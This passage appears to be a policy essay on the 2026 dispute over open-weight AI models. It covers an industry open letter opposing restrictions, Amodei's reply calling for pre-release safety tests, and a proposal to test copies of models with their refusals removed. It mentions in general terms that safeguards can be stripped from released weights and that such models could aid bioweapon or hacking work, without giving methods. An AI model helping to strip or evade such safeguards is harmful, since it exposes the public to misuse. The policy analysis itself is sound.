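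The argument became public in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter organised by Microsoft. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both offer mostly closed models. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

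On safeguard removal, the letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues against prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that a closed model's owner might miss. It also argues that relying on a handful of closed models would create single points of failure and leave customers dependent on the companies that own them. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

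Waiting for demonstrated harm before regulating a product, though sensible in most cases, is risky when nobody can withdraw the product, especially if the first clear demonstration might be an epidemic.

Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

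He also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he expected broad access to help attackers more, since an attacker might act quickly while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle such questions for each model.

The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. Amodei rejects a ban, and the letter praises rigorous evaluation. The security company CrowdStrike signed the letter, but its chief executive later told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". OpenAI also signed, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art.

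Neither text settles what happens when an open model fails the test. A test that only requires a model to refuse dangerous requests as released would mean little, because almost any developer could pass it. If the model has to remain safe after a skilled person has altered it, no very capable model could pass with today's defences, except perhaps one that had never learned the dangerous subject. A law requiring this would effectively ban the strongest open models. The critics are right to worry about this, and supporters of testing ought to say which version they want.

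Whether regulation entrenches large AI developers depends partly on its thresholds. A framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. This would protect competition by exempting universities and new startups, but it would also exempt a small, efficient laboratory that published a dangerous model.

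Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests, though that doesn't make either argument wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The Next Web points out that the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build the open-weight Kimi K3, which gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. Among the signatories, Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models and has bought Hugging Face, which hosts them.

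A more modest duty would avoid some of the difficulty. A law could require developers of the most capable models to test a copy with its refusals removed, give the results to the government, and let defenders use the model for a fixed period before publishing the weights. Developers would not have to prove that nobody could misuse the model, and most releases could go ahead. Z.ai did something like this voluntarily, so the idea is at least practical. A government would still need the power to stop a release if the tests showed that a copy without refusals could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

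An American law like this would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that published its weights on a Chinese site. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. He does not say the same about hacking, a capability that a government may want for itself.
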